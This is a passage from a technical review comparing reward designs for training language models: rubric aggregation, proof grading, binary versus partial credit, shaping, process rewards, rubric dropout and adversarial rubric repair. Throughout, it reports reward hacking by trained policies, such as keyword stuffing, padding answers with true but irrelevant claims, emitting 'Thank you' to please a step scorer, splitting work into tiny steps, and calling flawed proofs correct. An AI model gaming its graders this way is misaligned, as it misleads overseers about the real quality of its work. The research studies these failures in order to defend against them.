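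Its repair, GEAR, uses a small model to draw a graph of such dependencies before training. Each link has a factor $\lambda$, the share of a criterion's credit that survives if its prerequisite fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the prerequisite decides whether the criterion applies at all, as when a deduction for prescribing a drug unsafe in pregnancy depends on the patient being pregnant. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being met, its adjusted value is

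$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product runs over the prerequisites $j$. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

The potassium example has a strong prerequisite. The table gives the two criteria equal weight.

| Answer | Judge's values for explanation and conclusion | Plain sum | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains well, concludes well | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
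| Explains badly, concludes well | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Explains well, concludes badly | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the second answer, the value of the conclusion falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. The third answer loses almost nothing, even though it names low potassium as the cause after reading the level correctly.

GEAR therefore discounts a conclusion that lacks support, but it doesn't withdraw credit from good steps when the conclusion is wrong. It would still give 0.8 to the answer 14 in the problem with two equations. This makes it a better remedy for miracle steps, where a right result appears without support, than for sound steps that end in a wrong conclusion. The formula would allow credit for the steps to depend on the result, and a factor of 0 would then remove that credit when the result is wrong. But the instructions for legal questions forbid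 the model that draws the graph from making facts or reasoning depend on the conclusion.

### Why hard gating scored below the plain sum

The GEAR experiments also tested hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all of a criterion's credit when a prerequisite fails. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three training runs per entry.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
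|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Prerequisites written into the criteria, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because it removes too much credit. On 300 cases labelled by people, it kept only 23% of the credit that answers had earned with their prerequisites met, while GEAR kept 65%. If the judge wrongly rejects one basic criterion, the answer also loses every point that depends on it. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria achieved more than half of GEAR's gain over the plain sum without changing the arithmetic.

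This is evidence against strict gates that rely on a small model to judge many criteria. It is much weaker evidence against a single gate on a numerical result, because a program can check that result almost without error. Conjunctive grouping is also strict, and it did better than the plain sum in medicine.

The test may also undervalue hard gating, because the scores in the table are themselves rubric scores, given by a larger judge on questions held out from training. A benchmark that adds up criteria gives an unsupported conclusion the same credit as the plain sum did in training. A policy trained with hard gates might write more coherent answers with fewer loose points and score lower for it. The 2.4-point deficit on Qwen2.5-7B therefore shows that hard gating earned fewer points, but not necessarily that it produced worse answers.

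The same reasoning makes GEAR's lead more convincing, because the plain sum's training reward was much closer to the test measure and the plain sum still lost. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people also preferred GEAR's answer to the plain sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and didn't check the facts as experts, and the comparison didn't include hard gating. A better test of any of these rules would use questions with checkable results, as the SRaR experiments did, or blind comparisons by experts who don't see the rubric.

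### Marking proofs

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof, so there is no final number to check. Human examiners mark these proofs out of seven, and *QED-Nano* used similar marks as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B used it to grade the proofs during training.

Some schemes award many points for sound steps even when the conclusion is wrong. One problem asks for the number of pairs of grid paths that don't cross. The right answer, 1750, is worth one point, and the other six are for the method and the intermediate counts. A solution that gets only the last subtraction wrong would get five or six points, depending on whether the grader also deducts the scheme's one point for arithmetic errors.

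The schemes also limit credit for recited steps. In a problem that asks for a proof that a sequence eventually repeats, a solution gets no credit for saying that the sequence repeats because it is bounded, unless the solution proves the bound. A geometry scheme caps the score at three points if the proof assumes its central claim, even if everything after that is correct. This cap is a milder form of gating and, like GEAR, limits the credit for later steps when an earlier one lacks support.

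The project chose the strictest of five sets of grading instructions because it produced marks closest to those of human graders. The grader must give credit for other valid methods, but must also deduct points automatically when a proof omits a step in the grading scheme. These two rules can conflict when a proof takes an unusual route.

| Stage | ProofBench | IMO-ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
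| Original model | 19.5 | 20.4 | 55.8 |
| After imitating a larger model's proofs | 33.3 | 39.5 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on marks | 44.9 | 40.0 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 11.6 points on one proof benchmark and by only 0.5 on the other. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is more informative, because that test checks final answers and the policy did not train on answer-only questions. A policy that had learned only to recite steps that earn credit would be unlikely to improve there. Because the project did not train a comparable policy on binary marks, the gain can't be attributed to partial marks specifically.

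An experienced evaluator on the *QED-Nano* team compared a sample of the proofs with the marks given by Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the tests, and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. Gemini was sometimes slightly generous, and it was far too generous once, on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That solution relied on heavy computation and contained an algebraic error and many gaps. The team doesn't consider this deliberate reward hacking, since other models tried similar approaches. But reward hacking doesn't require intent, and one case isn't enough to tell whether training made such proofs more common. The policy was also trained against a different grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and any tricks it learned would be most likely to show in that grader's marks.

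Such graders may be unreliable. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested how well models check proofs in advanced mathematics, and counted a rejection as correct only if the model also located the error and gave the right reason. By this standard, the best model correctly rejected 55.8% of the faulty proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the grader in *QED-Nano*, accepted more than 95% of the valid proofs but correctly rejected only 32.0% of the faulty ones. Requiring correct reasons as well as correct verdicts lowered the models' average rate of correct rejections by 12.3 percentage points. The benchmark did not use *QED-Nano*'s marking schemes, which may make errors easier to find.

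Shao and colleagues had encountered the same fault while training the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. The verifier was rewarded for predicting the score that experts had given a proof, so it could earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the flaws it reported. To penalize invented flaws, they had a second model rate the verifier's analysis and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

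Their three-level scale is much coarser than a seven-point one, and it comes close to giving credit only when the whole argument is sound. A sound proof with minor errors or omissions still gets 0.5, but a proof with a fatal error gets 0 however many of its steps are correct.

The policy that wrote the proofs had a different weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

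$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The second term is high only if the policy's score for its own proof agrees with the verifier's and the policy's analysis is sound. A failed proof that the policy presents as correct earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The policy gets partial credit for recognising that its conclusion doesn't hold, whereas a plain sum gives credit for the steps that led to the conclusion. When the finished system could not fully solve a competition problem, it typically identified the genuine flaws in its proof.

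## Binary and partial credit trained on the same task

Few of the experiments described so far compare partial credit directly with a binary reward. Yuan and colleagues' policy did better on rubric scores than on final answers, while in medicine, graded credit for groups of criteria did about as well as strict credit. Further comparisons help separate two questions that people often treat as one.

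Binary and partial-credit rewards can be compared on their optimum, meaning the answers a policy would write if it maximised the reward perfectly, and on whether they give a usable signal when right answers are rare. The reward that is better on one criterion can be worse on the other. A binary check of a mathematical result has a good optimum but provides no signal while every attempt fails. A simple keyword count gives different scores to different answers on almost any question, but a policy that maximised it would write a list of keywords.

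### Similarity to a reference patch

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to repair software. The model saw a bug report with the relevant files and wrote a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The reference solution was the patch that the project's developers had accepted. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored its textual similarity to the reference:

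$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two patches. A second run used the same setup but gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

Under exact match, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because programmers rarely fix a bug with exactly the same characters. The similarity reward led to better repairs. Given the right files and one attempt per bug, the policy trained on similarity fixed 34.8% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which counts a bug as fixed only if the patch passes the project's tests. A model trained to imitate patches from the same collection fixed 29.6%.

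This is strong evidence about the signal but weak evidence against binary grading in general, because exact match rejects nearly every correct patch. A binary reward based on running the tests would accept those patches, but Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid running so many different projects.

Textual similarity can also rank a faulty patch above a correct one. Suppose the reference changes a line to "if count >= limit:". On that line alone, the faulty "if count > limit:" scores 0.97, while "if not count < limit:", which does the same as the reference, scores 0.82. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions. The benchmark result suggests that this did limited harm over 1,600 training steps.

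*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to each step of an expert's solution, for problems that a model can rarely solve by itself.

### Passing some of the tests

Programming exercises allow a fairer comparison, because a program can run the tests with little compute. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with each of two rewards: a binary reward for passing every test, and a partial reward equal to the share of tests passed. It used GRPO and, for one model, RLOO, a related method that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards. The table gives the share of 403 new problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

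| Model and method | One attempt, binary | One attempt, partial | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first row's runs, partial credit sped up early learning, but its lead then disappeared. With 16 attempts, the binary reward finished ahead in all four comparisons, but only by seven to nine problems.

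Both rewards give full marks only to a program that passes every test, so a difference in which programs score highest can't explain the result. A failure of partial credit to separate the attempts can't explain it either, because 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different values.

Li and colleagues therefore examined what a model would learn from the extra signal. For 392 tasks on which all 16 attempts had failed at least one test, they calculated that one training update would hardly change the probability of a known correct program. In 57.4% of the tasks, partial credit reinforced an attempt with an unpromising approach and discouraged one that needed only a small fix.

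In one task, the program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together, then divided the enormous product by the number at each position. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt took a workable approach but had a bug and passed fewer tests, so training pushed the policy towards the first approach, even though it was too slow to pass them all.

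The 57.4% is approximate because DeepSeek-R1 sorted the attempts by comparing them with a single correct program. Attempts that used a different core algorithm counted as unpromising, even if they were fixable.

Using partial credit for the first 256 steps and binary credit for the remaining 512 gave 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as binary credit throughout. But right answers were not very rare here. After either kind of training, the first model could solve about three quarters of the training tasks in at least one of its sampled attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends binary rewards for this situation, where some attempts in a group already pass and others fail.

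### Stalling on half-right answers

Partial credit can slow a policy down even when it ranks every answer correctly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified policy with one question and a finite list of answers. During training, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,(r(y) - V)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy writes a perfect answer 0.1% of the time and a mediocre one 10% of the time. The rewards are 1 for the perfect answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for all others, so the average is −0.818. The mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.162 and the perfect answer's at 0.001 × 1.818 = 0.0018, about 90 times more slowly. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every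 time and can stay there for an arbitrarily long period. Giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 prevents this.

The theorem assumes that training takes every possible answer into account, however rare. A sampled group of 16 would include the perfect answer only 1.6% of the time, and a binary reward would provide no training signal in the other groups. The proof also treats the answers as unrelated. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer need not block progress when it shares enough features with the best one. A solution with sound steps and a slip at the end often shares enough.

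They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the binary reward gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward taught both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards usually worked. But in some further runs with an unequal start, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with the binary reward, so the initial probabilities aren't enough to decide which reward to use.

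### Checking factual claims

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared binary and continuous rewards for factual accuracy. The reference for each question was a set of retrieved web pages. The binary reward was 1 if a judge found no contradiction between the answer and these pages, and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward, VeriScore, split the answer into claims and measured the share that the pages supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO.

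| Measure | Untrained | Share of claims supported | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Both rewards reduced errors, but only the continuous one made the answers clearly less helpful. The policy trained on it learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace details with safe generalities. An answer with eight supported claims and two false ones scores 0.8 under VeriScore. Adding ten trivial but true claims raises the score to 0.9, while the binary reward stays at 0 until the policy removes or corrects both errors.

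The binary reward also has a bad optimum, because an empty answer contradicts nothing. When Chen and colleagues used a weak KL penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. With a suitable penalty, the claims the policy dropped were mostly false. The number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

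The binary reward also gives full marks for "I don't know", which accounts for much of its lead on short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, the policy declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

The two rewards differ in what they measure as well as in scale: one is based on contradictions anywhere in the answer, the other on support for each claim. Two further runs help separate the effects of these differences. When the judge behind the binary reward rated answers from 0 to 10 instead, the policy exploited its bias towards certain styles, which is evidence for the binary scale. But turning VeriScore into a binary reward, with full marks for any answer above 0.5, still made answers less helpful. A binary score protects against padding only if padding can't raise an answer above the threshold.

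*Echo-N1* (2025) found a similar advantage in training for empathetic conversation. Its reward model estimated the probability that an answer was better than a reference answer. Converting that probability into a discrete verdict delayed reward hacking and gave better results than using the probability directly.

### Short answers from search agents

Results are less consistent for agents that search for information and then answer in a few words. The binary reward is exact match, and the continuous one is usually F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. If the reference is "4 July 1776", the wrong answer "4 July 1778" scores 4/6, or 0.67.

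In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with each reward. The table shows the share of exact matches on seven question sets.

| Reward | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.2% | 29.7% |
| F1 | 39.1% | 28.8% |
| F1 with penalties for not searching or not answering | 42.9% | 32.1% |

The policy trained on F1 scored lower than the one trained on exact match, even when F1 was the test measure. During training it increasingly gave no answer, while the accuracy of the answers it did give stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues attribute this to no answer and a wrong answer both earning zero, but that is equally true of exact match, so it doesn't explain why F1 in particular caused the collapse. They also didn't add the penalties to exact match, so the last row's lead may come from the penalties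 alone. In *What Broke & Why*, an agent trained only on F1 called its tools far too often before training collapsed.

Two earlier projects came to the opposite conclusion. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared F1 with exact match and a looser binary check, and got the best results from F1. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found that a match-based binary reward led the policy to write very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. Its check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference, since a strict comparison would reject such long answers. Switching to F1 helped because extra words lower the score. A correct three-word answer scores 1 by itself but 0.4 as part of a 12-word answer. The binary reward therefore encouraged padding more than the continuous one did, the reverse of what happened with factual claims.

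### Credit that the policy has to repay

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives credit for progress early and deducts it from later reward.

The designer first gives every stage of the task a potential, $\Phi$, that estimates how far along it is. For a mathematics problem, the potential could be 0.2 for each reference step completed so far. Each move from stage $s$ to stage $s'$ then earns the extra reward

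$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. If the potential is zero at the end, finishing the task takes back all the credit advanced along the way. Over a whole solution the intermediate values cancel:

$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \dots + (0 - \Phi_n) = -\Phi_0$$

Every answer to a question starts from the same potential, $\Phi_0$, so this total is the same for all of them, and only the reward for the result can make one answer better than another.

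The earlier problem with x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 shows how the shaped version differs from ordinary partial credit. The ordinary rubric gave 0.2 for each of four steps and 0.2 for the result. In the shaped version, the right result earns 1, and the steps earn only early credit toward that 1.

| Answer | Advance | Repayment | Reward for result | Shaped total | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
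| Four matching steps, result 14 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Four matching steps, result 10 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Another valid route, result 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The plain sum never asks for the 0.8 back, so it ranks the wrong answer above a valid solution by another route.

Not every form of partial credit reverses the order of answers in this way. Zhang and colleagues' step-matching rule always scores a right result above a wrong one, and a pass rate gives full marks only to a complete program. But a pass rate can still change which policy scores best. Suppose a model can write either a program that has a 60% chance of passing every test and otherwise passes none, or a safe program that always passes 84% of the tests. The safe program has the higher average pass rate, 84% against 60%, although it never solves the task.

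Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a classic failure of rewarding progress without penalizing its loss. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards its goal but had no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. If the reward had been based on a potential, the penalties and rewards in each loop would have cancelled out. The paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, only added progress rewards based on a potential are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

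This guarantee has a drawback under GRPO. If four answers are all wrong, their shaped totals are equal, and GRPO, which compares totals, gets no training signal from them, just as with binary grading. The intermediate rewards help only if the training method uses them as they arrive, for example through a second network that predicts future reward. Ordinary partial credit provides a signal in a group of wrong answers because it leaves them with different totals.

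### Adding up scores for steps

Experiments with process reward models show how quickly unearned credit can ruin training. These networks learn to score each step of a solution from examples of good and bad steps, so they don't use a reference solution for scoring.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces the resulting reward hacking to the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. The paper's method, PURE, instead gives the lowest step score to every step up to and including the worst one, and nothing to later steps.

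| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Outlines a plan | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Makes an algebraic error | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| States a wrong result | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores reinforces the restatement and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. A policy that stops after the plan would raise its total from 0.9 to 1.7, and adding similar remarks would raise it further. Taking the minimum instead removes the incentive to pad, because extra steps can never raise the total. But the policy still scores higher if it stops after the plan, since its lowest step score is then +0.8.

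Training went as this example suggests. With the sum, the policy learned to think about problems without solving them, and training collapsed at step 25. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps. Around step 270, the policy began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The network gave these high scores because it scored each step without information that the reply would end there.

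The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the best checkpoint of each run.

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.5% |
| Binary, final result | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus the final result for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on step scores matched the binary reward's accuracy in about 30% of the training steps, but Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used step scores alone. Also checking the final result for a tenth of the problems made training much more stable. This combination beat the binary reward by 5 points, but that lead depends heavily on one 40-question benchmark, where it solved nine more questions. With two other base models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

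Binary checking was also exploited. In a run with doubled step rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for the same incentive in existing data, without training a policy. They used about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labelled +1 or −1, and added these labels to the reward for a right answer. About 30% of the solutions that scored highest for their question were wrong. Long, plausible reasoning could earn more points than the reward for a right answer.

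One of their corrections subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its steps. Labels of +1, +1 and −1 become +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33, which add up to zero, so the step credit cancels over the whole solution, as it does in potential-based shaping. After the correction, no wrong answer in this dataset ranked first.

### Crediting only the correct opening

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and these correct openings made up 34% of the steps on average. On eight of 30 competition problems, the solving model failed in all 32 attempts but found the answer when it continued from one of its own correct openings.

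The VPPO method gives every word of a correct solution a value of 1. In a wrong solution, the words of the correct opening get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average from each value. If every solution in a group is wrong and each has a correct opening that takes up a third of its length, the average is 0.17. The words in the openings get an advantage of +0.33 and the rest get −0.17, so the policy still learns something from a group with no correct solutions.

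The comparison covered eight mathematics benchmarks and included two other methods that give partial credit to the solution as a whole.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Binary | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final result mixed with average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Wrong solutions credited by their share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
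| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Partial credit for the whole solution did worse than binary grading in five of six cases, while VPPO did better in all three of its cases. This fits the evidence from *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* that it matters where in a solution the credit goes. VPPO also drops GRPO's division by the spread, a change that helped by itself in Fan and Yoon's experiments, so the credit for openings may not explain the whole gain.

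The first version of VPPO led to reward hacking. It recognised steps by labels such as "Step 3", and the policy began to split its work into many tiny steps. A mistake then invalidated only a small step, so more of the text before it counted as correct. Liu and colleagues then withheld credit from the end of each correct opening, over a length equal to the question's. The number of steps fell sharply and accuracy improved, although the method still depends on labels the policy writes itself.

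## Changing the checklist during or before training

Most policies train against the same rubric from start to finish, so a trick that earns points once keeps earning them. Many criteria also recur across questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the question. The paper's method removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, whereas grouping criteria or checking for evidence changes how a program scores the rubric.

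They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded the trained model's answers on HealthBench Hard or on 368 held-out ResearchQA questions. They tracked Claude's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of overclaimed criteria, meaning those that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

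Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. A constant difference in generosity between the two judges would not make their scores move in opposite directions.

### Why a template should pay less

At each step, the program picks a random subset of at least three criteria and calculates the reward from those alone. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same subset, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge grades the full list in one call anyway, so dropout requires no extra grading.

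Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Three concern style (headings, a summary, plain language) and three concern content (the dose, a warning, when to see a doctor). A focused answer meets only the three content criteria. A template with good style and a stock warning meets four criteria, so it always beats the focused answer under the full rubric. If dropout keeps three of the six criteria, there are 20 possible subsets. The table compares the focused answer with three rivals, the template and two padded answers. The last column gives each rival's average GRPO advantage in a group split evenly between that rival and the focused answer. With the full rubric, this advantage is 1 in every row.

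| Rival answer | Wins | Ties | Loses | Average lead in reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, meets four criteria | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Padded, meets all but one content criterion | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Padded, meets all six | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The average lead is the same as under the full rubric. Yang and colleagues show more generally that, before GRPO divides by the spread, dropout changes the expected advantage only by a constant factor. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose advantage comes from a single heavily weighted criterion.

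Dividing by the spread gives any lead in this example the same advantage, so the result depends on how often an answer leads. The template loses 70% of its advantage, while the answer that covers everything loses 5%. Dropout should therefore discourage tricks that satisfy a few generic criteria, but does very little against coverage padding.

### Results by dropout rate

The next table shows the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's averages over steps 400 to 600, or to 540 for the 60% run.

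| Criteria dropped | Claude's score | Gap between judges | Overclaimed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| 20% | 28.7% | 40.2 | 39.5% |
| 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 38.9% |
| 40% | 28.5% | 41.3 | 38.5% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| 60% | 27.7% | 42.6 | 37.8% |

These differences are small. Yang and colleagues trained only the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with the same dropout settings. At a dropout rate of 50%, it averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the repeat. It averaged 23.2% without dropout, so the repeat run showed no benefit.

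The evidence from science is stronger. Dropout raised the late score of the largest policy from 50.4% to 57.4%, and both rates tested helped at all three policy sizes. But dropout mainly slowed the decline. Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so a developer who can run occasional checks with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping training at that peak.

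Dropout also left much of the false credit in place. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 88.3% of the criteria for the large science policy trained with 50% dropout, and Claude accepted 53.4%. About 39% of the credit was therefore still false by Claude's standard, as was about 44% in medicine.

The gains were largest for criteria that require analysis. In science, the share of comparison criteria that Claude accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, and the share of criteria about limitations rose from 52.4% to 64.8%. In medicine, the share of communication criteria it accepted barely changed, from 35.4% to 35.9%. Claude accepted only 0.5% of the criteria that asked for citations, with or without dropout, which removes criteria at random and so can't teach a policy which papers exist.

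None of the three measures penalises padding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a policy can score higher on a correctly applied rubric and still write worse answers. Dropout can't correct this, because no subset of a checklist will penalise unnecessary text if the full checklist doesn't.

### Criteria that repeat each other

Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. Compared with ordinary dropout, it raised Claude's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three model sizes, and lowered overclaiming by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, using the later of two runs with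 each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

One of the medical rubrics also has a fault that neither version fixes. The question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". These criteria directly reward keyword stuffing. Dropout makes the reward less consistent, but only rewriting the rubric would remove it.

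### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that checks a rubric for faults before any policy trains on it. The method targets missing criteria and criteria that are too vague. For example, if a rubric checks only the name of France's capital, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. A vague criterion might ask for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition contains.

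The method starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the question alone, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and states what is wrong with it.
2. A judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which never sees the rubric, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
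4. A repair model revises the rubric, changing as little as possible.
5. The judge grades the same answer again, and it must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer also checks that the revision catches the fault without excluding other valid answers.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. By default, GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite plays every other role, so the attacker and the model that confirms its attacks may miss the same things.

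Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher in 70.1% of cases, the best earlier method in 74.0%, and RubricArmor in 77.1%. Much of the gain came from having the attacker write out deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when it only described possible faults, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the repairs did not simply give a policy more items to cover.

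The clearer criteria also helped weak judges. GPT-4o-mini's judging accuracy on JudgeBench, one of the three test suites, rose from 63% to 71%. RubricArmor may therefore reduce false credit as well as gaps in the rubric.

The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on HealthBench Hard.

| Policy and test | Untrained | Original rubrics | Best earlier method | RubricArmor |
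|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

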